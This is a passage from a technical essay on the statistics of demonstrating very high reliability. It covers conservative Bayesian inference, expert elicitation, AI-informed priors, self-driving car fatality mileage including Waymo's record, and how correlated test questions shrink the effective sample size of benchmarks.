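Some systems have reliability targets so demanding that no affordable test is long enough to verify them. Littlewood and Strigini discussed the requirement that critical equipment on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate each critical system has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

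They assumed a constant failure rate and a flat prior over it. The formula for the billing assistant's next tasks then has a close counterpart for a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the system has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Before assigning a 50% chance to another billion hours without failure, the assessor would need to observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take one copy of the system about 114,000 years.

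An informative prior can justify confidence in much longer operation than was tested only if it already expresses nearly that much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini asked what prior belief would give a system a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after it had run for 1,000 hours without failure. In one of their solutions, the prior chance of surviving a million hours was already 46%, and the test raised it to 50%. In another, the prior chance was 49.9%.

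Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a failure probability of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With ten copies on test, the average wait for one failure would be 114,155 years. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, and a single failure would be weak evidence about the rate anyway.

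Finding and fixing faults during testing does not remove the limit. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, a 3.6-fold increase in the average time between failures took almost 12 times as much total testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs to the aircraft target and found that discovering the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

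The limit depends on how fast the tests can run compared with real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day in use but testers can run ten a second, they could see its first failure after about 1.3 years instead of a million. Flight control software receives at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so testing it at that rate would save no time.

In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the obstacle becomes doubt about the test equipment and the oracle. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on the reliability an assessor can support, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. That limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

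### Records of similar systems

If the tests cannot supply enough confidence, the rest has to come from earlier evidence, such as the maker's record. Suppose a development method has met its reliability target in each of n earlier projects. Littlewood and Strigini treated the projects as independent trials with a uniform prior, which gives the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row, and each of those systems would need a long history of use before anyone could count it as a success.

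The calculation also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether an automatic landing system resembles a fly-by-wire system, in which a computer passes the pilot's commands to the aircraft's control surfaces. They knew of no measure of similarity that could answer the question. A record can justify a strong prior only if it is long, includes failures as well as successes, and covers systems that differ from the new one in ways known not to matter.

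One way to judge whether a prior is too strong is to convert it into an equivalent number of tests. A Beta prior with parameters 1 and 1,001 gives the same results as a uniform prior followed by 1,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who uses it should be able to point to earlier evidence worth as much as 1,000 failure-free tests of the system in question.

### Verification evidence

Some evidence, such as a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, concerns whether a system contains faults at all. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that such evidence supports a "probability of perfection", the probability that the software will never fail because of a design fault. The evidence does not directly support a claim that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

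Zhao and colleagues describe how an assessor of self-driving cars could arrive at that probability. The assessor starts with the share of similar systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation, then lowers it somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. This method best suits a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and contains no machine learning, because engineers cannot prove that the learned parts are correctly designed.

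A proof can be wrong, and even a valid proof applies only to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. A mistaken proof gives no information about how often the system fails, and that rate can greatly affect the result. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no faults, and the system then passes 2,994 tests. The assessor's confidence rises to 99.4% if a faulty system would fail once in 1,000 demands, but only to 90.3% if it would fail once in 100,000.

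The historical share that Zhao and colleagues need may also be hard to find. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such a record, the 90% in this example would be a guess.

### Asking experts

When there is no usable record, assessors can turn to experts in the field. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) to organise this as a group exercise. A facilitator leads the experts as they share what they know and work towards a distribution they can agree on (Gosling, 2018, *SHELF*).

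In *Expert elicitation*, Oakley describes two difficulties. The experts must think carefully about their uncertainty without being far too confident or too hesitant, and the analyst must turn a few simple judgements into a complete distribution. The second difficulty matters a great deal when failure probabilities are small. Suppose the experts agree that the failure probability p is equally likely to be above or below 1 in 10,000, and has a 5% chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000. Lognormal and gamma distributions can both fit these judgements, but the lognormal gives a 5% chance that p is below 1 in 100,000 and the gamma gives 19%, although the experts expressed no view on that range. Zhao and colleagues object to complete priors for this reason, and prefer to use only the judgements that an assessor can justify.

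Overconfidence is common among experts. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields. The experts gave a median for each quantity and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. For about three quarters of the experts, a standard statistical test rejected their stated probabilities at the 5% level.

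The studies used Cooke's method, which scores each expert on calibration questions whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains the scoring. An expert's statistical accuracy is, roughly, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly. Two true values out of ten falling outside the 90% ranges is not suspicious, because a well-calibrated expert would do at least that badly 26% of the time. Such an expert would miss seven or more only about once in 100,000 attempts. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving uselessly wide ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, usually gives no weight to experts below a chosen level of accuracy, and takes a weighted average of the experts'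 distributions.

To test the method, Cooke and colleagues repeatedly set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the product of the two scores in 42 of the 49 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since its average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfect assessor would average 0.5. Equal weighting alone therefore removes much of the overconfidence, because the combined distribution is wide when the experts disagree.

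This depends on averaging the distributions themselves. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the originals and which both experts consider unlikely. Colson and Cooke report that averaging endpoints produced distributions that failed the 5% test in 18 of 33 studies.

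Much of this evidence comes from the inventor of the method and his co-authors. An early check by another researcher, Robert Clemen, found performance weights ahead in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. But Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone. The weights for individual experts are less dependable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, seven experts could receive either no weight or full weight, depending on which 13 questions the analyst used.

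For an AI system, the calibration questions could cover the measured failure rates of similar systems already in service. Good answers would justify some trust in an expert's estimates for a new system with a similar failure rate. They would give less support to an estimate of 1 in 100,000 if all the known rates were near 1 in 100.

### Predictions by AI models

An AI model can also supply a prior. Some researchers simply ask a language model for one, including for the rates of adverse events in clinical trials, which are close relatives of failure rates. Another approach has a model label cases that nobody has checked, and counts its labels as extra data with a chosen weight. Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, studied what happens when those labels are biased. (This is Sean O'Hagan, not the Tony O'Hagan who worked on SHELF.)

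One experiment estimated the 25th percentile of gene activity across 61,150 yeast DNA sequences, using 250 to 1,000 real measurements and a model's predictions for the other sequences. When the predictions had the same total weight as the measurements, the 90% credible intervals almost never contained the true value. In a second experiment, on age and income, the intervals became less reliable as the real sample grew, because the weight of the predictions grew with it. The bias therefore stayed while the intervals got narrower.

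When estimating an average, if the AI labels have γ times the weight of the real ones, the bias is γ/(1 + γ) times the AI's error. Suppose a billing assistant fails in 4% of conversations, but an AI grader finds failures in only 2%. With equal weights, the estimate will settle near 3%, however many conversations the company checks.

Choi and O'Hagan's remedy is to correct the predictions before using them. They compare the model's predictions with real labels for the same cases, then shift the predictions so that the two distributions match. In both experiments, this brought the intervals' coverage back to about the intended 90%. In a third experiment, GPT-5.5 predicted which of six skin diseases each patient had, to help train a classifier that had only 58 labelled patients. The corrected predictions raised the classifier's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, compared with at most 1.5 points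 for the uncorrected ones.

None of these experiments involved rare failures, which would be much harder to handle. If 300 checked conversations contain no failures, matching the AI's labels to them turns every failure the AI predicted into a success. The prior and the data would then contain only successes, and the method would estimate the failure probability as exactly zero. To justify such a prior, the company would need checked conversations that include enough failures to measure how often the AI grader misses one.

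## Worst-case inference over a set of priors

Assessors can often defend one or two statements about a system's failure probability, but rarely a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only those statements. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 for conventional safety-critical systems such as nuclear protection software, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to self-driving cars.

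Suppose the assessor of the billing assistant has studied its design and the record of similar assistants, and can defend one claim, that there is a 50% chance it fails in at most 1 conversation in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit this claim. Some put the other 50% just above 1 in 10,000, and others put it near certain failure. In principle, the assessor updates every one of these priors on the test results, calculates the posterior confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, and reports the lowest figure. After 2,994 conversations without a failure, that figure is 93.7%. Anyone who accepts the 50% and the failure model should therefore be at least 93.7% confident, whatever else they believe about the assistant.

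### The worst prior after a clean record

Nobody can update infinitely many priors one at a time, so the method relies on a theorem that identifies the worst one. Let ε be the engineering goal (1 in 10,000 here), θ the prior probability that the system meets it, and b the looser bound that the assessor wants to claim (1 in 1,000). The posterior confidence in b is the share of the updated weight that lies at or below b. The chance of n clean tests, (1 − p)^n, falls as the failure probability p rises, so the following choices make that share as small as possible:

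- The weight θ has to lie somewhere at or below ε. It shrinks most in the update if it all sits at ε, where a clean record is least likely.
- The remaining weight, 1 − θ, could lie between ε and b, but there it would support the claim. The worst prior puts all of it above b.
- Above b, a clean record is most likely just past b, so weight placed there survives the tests best.

The worst prior therefore has only two points, with θ at ε and 1 − θ just above b. Bayes' theorem then gives the guaranteed confidence:

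P(p ≤ b, given n clean tests) ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

The formula is easier to read as odds. The assessor starts with odds of θ to 1 − θ, and n clean tests multiply them by about e^(n(b − ε)). In the example, the starting odds are even and 2,994 clean conversations multiply them by 14.8, which gives 93.7% confidence. Reaching 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes 3,270 clean conversations. The assessor would need only 830 with θ at 0.9, but 5,710 with θ at 0.1. The uniform prior required 2,994, which is between those two figures.

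The guarantee no longer holds if the assessor claims a bound tighter than the goal. All of the weight θ could then lie between the bound and the goal, where the claim is false, so the worst-case confidence is zero however long testing continues. To claim 1 in 20,000, the assessor would need evidence for a further statement about failure probabilities that low.

### Fatality-free miles for self-driving cars

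*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. Under classical statistics, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

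Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). Their engineering goal was a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

The prior reduces the required mileage from 275 million to 69 million miles. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% sure that they are as safe, so the road test only has to raise that confidence to 95%. The two methods require the same mileage when θ is about 0.49.

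Prior confidence in a less ambitious goal would still reduce the required mileage. If the assessor were 90% confident only that the cars have half the human fatality rate, the requirement would be 137 million miles, half the classical figure. But as the goal approaches the bound, the requirement grows without limit. If the goal is a fatality rate only 10% below that of human drivers, the requirement is about 686 million miles even with 90% prior confidence.

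### How a fatality changes the calculation

Earlier versions of CBI covered only tests without failures. Zhao and colleagues extended the theorem to tests with failures, because cars sometimes crash. With k failures in n miles, the likelihood is p^k(1 − p)^(n − k), which rises until p equals the observed rate k/n and then falls. The worst case now usually puts the weight θ at the lowest failure probability that the assessor considers possible, because a failure would be extremely unlikely there. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in 10^15 miles, reasoning that a tyre or an engine can fail even if the driving software is perfect.

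They compared the methods for one fatality and for 43. The larger number is what they would expect over the 4.97 billion miles in another RAND calculation, which concerned cars 20% safer than human drivers. These are the miles needed for 95% confidence:

| Method | At most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, after 1 fatality | At most 8.72 deaths per billion miles, after 43 fatalities |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (RAND) | 243 million | 4.97 billion |
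| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 948 million | 6.33 billion |
| CBI with θ = 0.9 | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The classical row is not quite comparable with the others. A fleet with 43 deaths in 4.97 billion miles has an observed rate almost equal to the bound, so this record can't give 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. RAND's figure is the mileage at which such a record would support the easier claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. A classical test of the bound in the table would need nearly the same mileage as the uniform prior.

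Much of the gap between conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) and the other Bayesian methods comes from the floor, the lowest fatality rate the prior allows. If the floor were one death in 10^12 miles, the CBI requirement after one fatality would fall from 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. The floor makes no difference when there have been no fatalities, so an assessor might choose it carelessly and discover its large effect only after the first death.

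A single fatality also removes the advantage of a strong prior. For the original claim of human-level safety, it raises the required mileage from 275 million miles to 435 million under a uniform prior, and from 69 million to about 1.56 billion under CBI with θ at 0.9.

### What Waymo's record would support

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas, almost exactly the distance in RAND's first calculation.

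Whether those miles were free of failures depends on the definition of failure. Reyes Law's *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026 and finds no proof that a Waymo caused a death. In San Francisco in January 2025, an SUV drove at high speed into a line of cars stopped behind a Waymo at a red light, according to the company's account in Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In Dallas, police said a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026)). The Dallas crash happened in August and outside the five areas, so those miles include two fatal crashes.

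The table gives the confidence that the cars' fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 rate for human drivers, with the same goal and floor as before.

| Method | No fatalities counted | Two fatalities counted |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 94.8% | 57% |
| CBI with θ = 0.9 | 99.4% | practically zero |
| CBI with θ = 0.1 | 67% | practically zero |

Neither count matches the human benchmark. The national rate includes every road death regardless of fault, so leaving out deaths that other drivers caused favours Waymo. Counting every fatal crash that involved a Waymo is biased against Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Fault makes a large difference. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

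CBI gives practically zero in the last column because the crashes contradict the prior. If the cars met the hundredfold goal, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in this mileage would be about 1 in 2,300. The observed rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles lies between the goal and the human rate, and the assessor has stated no belief about that range. Even if the assessor were also 98% confident that the cars have at most half the human fatality rate, the guaranteed confidence would still be below 1%.

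The prior matters less for more common events. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such crashes is about a seventh of the human benchmark.

All of these results assume that the car and its driving conditions stayed the same throughout the recorded mileage. Judging by the earlier total in Waymo (2026), the company added about 50 million miles between March and June. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company has since paused its freeway rides after incidents in construction zones.

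### Partial beliefs and future demands

An assessor may want the probability that the next m demands all succeed, rather than the confidence in a bound. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst-case prior for that question. They applied it to the case that Littlewood and Wright analysed in 1997, in which a uniform prior requires 4,602 demands without a failure.

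To see how much of that result depends on the full shape of the uniform prior, they kept only three facts about it. The uniform prior gives a probability of 0.0001% to failure probabilities up to 1 in a million, 0.0099% to those between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and 99.99% to anything higher. The total numbers of demands needed are then:

| Claim | Uniform prior, no failures | CBI, no failures | Uniform prior, one failure | CBI, one failure |
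|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance that the next 46 succeed | 4,602 | 46,861 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 90% chance that the next 500 succeed | 4,602 | 49,322 | 9,450 | 54,417 |
| 82% chance that the next 1,000 succeed | 4,602 | 51,882 | 9,681 | 56,634 |

With no failures, CBI needs ten or eleven times as many demands. The uniform prior spreads its 99.99% evenly up to certain failure, and a short test eliminates most of that range. The worst prior can put the same 99.99% at a single point. For the last claim in the table, that point is a failure probability of about 1 in 4,600, which is high enough to give a 19% chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands but low enough for a system to pass thousands of tests.

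The uniform prior's figure of 4,602 therefore depends on its even spread above 1 in 10,000, and an assessor would seldom have evidence for that spread. If the assessor could justify probabilities for more, narrower ranges, the CBI result would approach the uniform one. But moving a boundary without adding ranges can lower or raise the requirement. When Salako and Muhammad lowered the upper boundary from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 and then to 1 in 100,000, the requirement for the first claim fell from 46,861 to about 39,000 and then rose to 40,440.

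Once a system has failed, stating probabilities for only two ranges of its failure probability p is not enough to give a useful bound. Suppose an assessor has stated only the probability that p is at most 1 in 10,000, and the system then fails once and succeeds a million times. One prior consistent with that statement puts all the weight below the boundary at exactly zero and the rest close to 1. The failure rules out zero, leaving only values close to 1. The guaranteed chance of further success is therefore zero, however many successes are observed.

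A third range removes this problem only if its boundaries are low enough. If the middle range ends at 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed chance of 1,000 clean demands cannot exceed 37% once a failure has occurred, because all the probability in the middle range may lie at its upper end. Salako and Muhammad conclude that the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

Confidence that software is fault-free supports strong predictions only until the first failure. Suppose the evidence supports a 90% probability that the software contains no faults, and nothing else. After any number of demands without failure, CBI guarantees at least a 97.4% chance of completing the same number again without failure, whereas the flat prior of Littlewood and Strigini gave 50%. A single failure rules out the possibility that the software is fault-free and reduces the guarantee to zero.

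### Why no prior is cautious for every question

Zhao and colleagues show that using one pessimistic prior throughout a safety case can produce optimistic results, because the worst prior depends on the question.

In the earlier example of cars with θ at 0.9 and the hundredfold goal, an assessor may want the expected fatality rate, the average over the posterior, after 100 million fatality-free miles. The worst prior still puts 90% of the probability at the goal, with the other 10% at about 1.05 deaths per 100 million miles. A higher rate would mean more deaths but would be less compatible with the clean record, and the expected rate is highest at this value.

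If the assessor reuses that prior to find the confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers, the answer is 100%, because both of the prior's points lie below the human rate of 1.09. The correct worst case is 96.4%. Using the worst prior for the confidence question to find the expected rate is also optimistic. After 271.3 million fatality-free miles, it gives 1.7 deaths per 10 billion miles, while the true worst case is 2.5.

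The worst case for a question is the lowest answer that any allowed prior gives, or the highest if the question is about a rate of harm. A borrowed prior can therefore match the worst case or give a more favorable answer, but it can't give a more cautious one.

When a system fails during its test campaign, Littlewood and Wright showed that the more conservative approach is to keep all the results, count the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. This requires more testing than fixing the fault, discarding the earlier results and starting again, which may seem strict. With a uniform prior and a requirement of 4,602 clean demands, restarting leads to at most 9,204 demands in total, even if the failure came on the last one. Keeping the results leads to a total between 9,229 and 9,681, depending on which of the three claims the assessor wants to make.

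### Conservatism and sensitivity analysis

CBI uses much of the same mathematics as robust Bayesian analysis. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive a result is to the inference's inputs. But Salako and Muhammad point out that the two methods have different purposes. A sensitivity analysis finds both the lowest and the highest posterior result over the set of priors, and a small gap between them shows that the choice of prior matters little. CBI is used only to check whether the lowest result is good enough.

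After 2,994 clean conversations, with θ at 0.1, the posterior confidence that the billing assistant fails at most once in 1,000 conversations can be anywhere from 62% to 100%, because the remaining 90% of the prior weight could lie on either side of the bound. In a sensitivity analysis, this range would mean that the data don't settle the matter. A CBI assessor would accept the assistant if they needed only 60% confidence and reject it if they needed 95%. A range from 30% to 32% would be robust to the choice of prior but too low to support the claim.

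Both approaches can also account for doubts about the failure model. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which Salako and Zhao used CBI to relax the assumption that tests are independent, and found that small departures from independence can change the result considerably.

### Is the method too pessimistic?

The two-point priors look absurd as descriptions of belief, because no assessor thinks that a car must have either the goal's fatality rate or one just above the human rate. Salako and Muhammad answer that the assessor's beliefs are the stated probabilities, and that the worst prior is one that those beliefs don't rule out. They call it "misguided" to object that a guaranteed reliability of zero is too conservative, since the method can be only as conservative as the beliefs and observations allow.

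Zhao and colleagues add that CBI sometimes requires less testing than the classical method, as the 69-million-mile figure shows. They argue that a disappointing result reveals a gap between the evidence and the claim, which helps engineers decide what to verify next. This is a good defence of CBI as a way to examine an argument. An assessor who considers the worst prior ridiculous must have a reason, and can state it as a further belief and defend it.

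The defence is weaker when the result is used to make a decision. Salako and Muhammad describe their method as a choice between accepting the software and rejecting it, where rejection has a fixed and acceptable value. That may suit a reactor whose operators can keep an existing protection system, but it suits self-driving cars less well, because rejecting them leaves human drivers on the road with a known rate of fatal accidents. If the cars are safer, delaying them causes more deaths, which a worst case calculated only for acceptance does not include.

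CBI's treatment of failures is also open to the technical objection that it updates each prior separately, without comparing how well the priors predicted the results. In the example with one failure and a million successes, the guarantee of zero came from a prior under which such a record was almost impossible. An assessor could discard the priors that predicted worst, much as the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues discards theories that have become implausible, but would then need to justify a cut-off.

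CBI is not pessimistic enough in another respect, because it takes the worst case over whatever the assessor left unspecified but assumes that the stated beliefs are correct. If the evidence about the cars justified a θ of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the 69 million fatality-free miles would support 76% confidence in human-level safety instead of 95%. Salako and Muhammad suggest replacing exact probabilities such as θ with ranges. For a record with no failures, the assessor can simply use the lowest θ in the range, because the guaranteed confidence rises with θ.

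## Dependence between tests of one system

Conservative Bayesian inference protects an assessor against a badly chosen prior, but most of the calculations so far assumed that the tests are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). If the results of one system's tests tend to come out alike, a long clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. (Whether two different models or safeguards fail together is a separate question.)

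### Why failures come together

Inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, in what engineers call a failure region. Real inputs also tend to change gradually, so a system that enters such a region may stay there for a while. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives the examples of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions, and of an aircraft whose control systems come under growing stress in bad weather. Language models have failure regions too. Mathematics problems containing the fraction 2/7 caused most of one model's errors.

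One failure can also cause the next. If an error corrupts the software's internal state, later runs start from the corrupted state. AI agents are especially prone to this because they carry notes, files and conversation history from step to step. An agent that writes down the wrong account number may act on it many times. An assessor can make the results more nearly independent by wiping the agent's memory between tests, but the tests then leave out a cause of failure that exists in real use.

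In benchmarks, the dependence usually comes from how people wrote the questions. A reading test has several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Other benchmarks include translations of one question into many languages, or variants of it generated from a template.

### Effective sample size

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0, two questions from the same group are no more alike than two from different groups. If ρ is 1, the model gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. For n questions in groups of m, the effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would measure the average score equally precisely:

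n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 questions come in groups of 10 and the correlation within each group is 0.3, they carry as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 270, independent questions. Writing more questions for the same 100 groups would help little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.3, or about 333.

The denominator, called the design effect, grows with group size, so even a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials, gives an example with a correlation of 0.01. The standard error grows by only 4% with 10 people in each group but more than triples with 1,000.

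*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on the maintenance of industrial equipment, is an extreme case of dependence between test questions. It has several thousand questions, generated from a set of rules, with an average of about 45 questions per rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.90, so the effective sample size is only 127 to 133. At an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is therefore 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the three leading models. A calculation that treats the questions as i.i.d. gives a margin of 1.2 points.

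Repeated attempts at one item also form a group. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when a language model graded the same answer ten times, the grades gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent grades, depending on the model and prompt. A company that has one AI grader check each billing conversation ten times therefore learns little more than it would from one or two independent checks.

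The formula needs care when no test has failed, because it describes the precision of an average, and the probability of a clean record depends on more than ρ. With a uniform prior, 1,000 independent clean tests give 63% confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000. Replacing 1,000 with 270 lowers this to 24%. The beta-binomial, a fuller model, gives each group its own failure probability, drawn from a Beta distribution. With the same correlation of 0.3, the confidence is about 35%. When failures are rare, 270 is close to the lowest effective number of tests that this correlation allows, so using it gives a cautious estimate.

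Dependence between prompts can also make a benchmark too small even when it appears large enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing a test of 299 prompts. AdvBench has 520 prompts, but Kaur's results apply only when prompts are approximately independent. If 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, a model with a 1% harm rate would have about a 10% chance of producing no harmful responses under the beta-binomial model, compared with 0.5% if the prompts were independent.

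### Error bars for grouped questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed that evaluators of language models borrow a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. It starts from the ordinary standard error of the average score and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs, counting each in both orders. If the model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the results within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

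Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column converts each ratio into an effective sample size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

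DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. The MGSM figure implies a correlation of about 0.28 within groups of ten, so the 0.3 used in the earlier example is realistic.

The clustered standard error is still a large-sample approximation. Bowyer and colleagues tested it and other methods on simulated benchmarks with grouped questions. They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They used the same design in their tests with independent questions, where nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem had only 92.5% coverage at 100 questions.

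Each group had its own accuracy, drawn from a Beta distribution around the model's overall accuracy, with a parameter d controlling how much accuracy varied between groups. The Bayesian method used the same structure. It drew 10,000 combinations of overall accuracy and d from the prior, weighted each by how well it predicted the number of correct answers in every group, and computed the credible interval from the weighted draws. Only this method reached its target at every sample size. Miller's correction fell short on small samples, and so did the Wilson interval, which had worked well for independent questions but ignores groups.

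The simulated accuracies had again been drawn from the Bayesian method's own uniform prior, so Bowyer and colleagues repeated both sets of tests with true accuracies concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, leaving the method's prior unchanged. With independent questions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide when there were few questions, but less so as the number grew. With grouped questions, their coverage stayed close to the target. Further tests with the true accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% or 95% gave similar results.

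These checks varied only the overall accuracy. They always drew the spread parameter d from the distribution that the method assumed, which makes strong correlation typical. The median correlation is about 0.59, and only about one simulated benchmark in ten has a correlation below 0.3. The simulations therefore don't show how the method would perform if its prior for the dependence were wrong. They also provide little evidence about rare failures, because the highest fixed accuracy was 95%.

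When a benchmark has very few groups, its results can't show how much the groups differ. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a large pool of templates. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the pool's true score 99% of the time when each problem came from a different template. When all 100 came from ten templates, the intervals were just as narrow, but the score varied more than three times as much and coverage fell to 51%. Resampling whole templates, which resembles Miller's correction, raised coverage only to 85%.

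Qiu estimated the correlation from other data and widened the interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% whenever several problems shared a template. The method also worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, with the correlation estimated from the public results of ten earlier systems. Resampling failed completely when all the tasks came from one repository, because there were no other repositories to draw from. A Bayesian model can still produce an interval from one repository, but its width then depends largely on the prior for how much repositories differ. Qiu's method did less well at estimating the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, with only 76% coverage on ten templates.

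All these methods require knowing which questions belong to the same group. If nobody has recorded the groups, the Bayesian model in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers them from the prompts and treats their number as unknown.

### A model of failures in sequence

A stream of billing conversations has no passages or templates that divide it into groups. For cases like this, Salako and Zhao use a model that Klotz published in 1973. Its two parameters are the failure probability p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. For the overall share of failures to stay at p, the probability that a success is followed by a failure must be (1 − λ)p/(1 − p).

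If λ equals p, a failure makes the next one neither more nor less likely, and the model reduces to the i.i.d. one. If λ is higher, failures and successes come in runs, which is positive dependence. If it is lower, they tend to alternate. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is:

P(n clean tests) = (1 − p) · [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n − 1)

If p is 1 in 1,000, an assistant has a 5% chance of passing 2,994 independent tests. The chance rises to 22% if λ is 0.5 and 74% if λ is 0.9. When λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so a new run starts only about a tenth as often as with independent tests, and a test campaign can easily fall between two runs. If λ is 1, every later test has the same result as the first. The assistant then has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests, so passing them all is almost no evidence about p.

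### When more clean tests lower confidence

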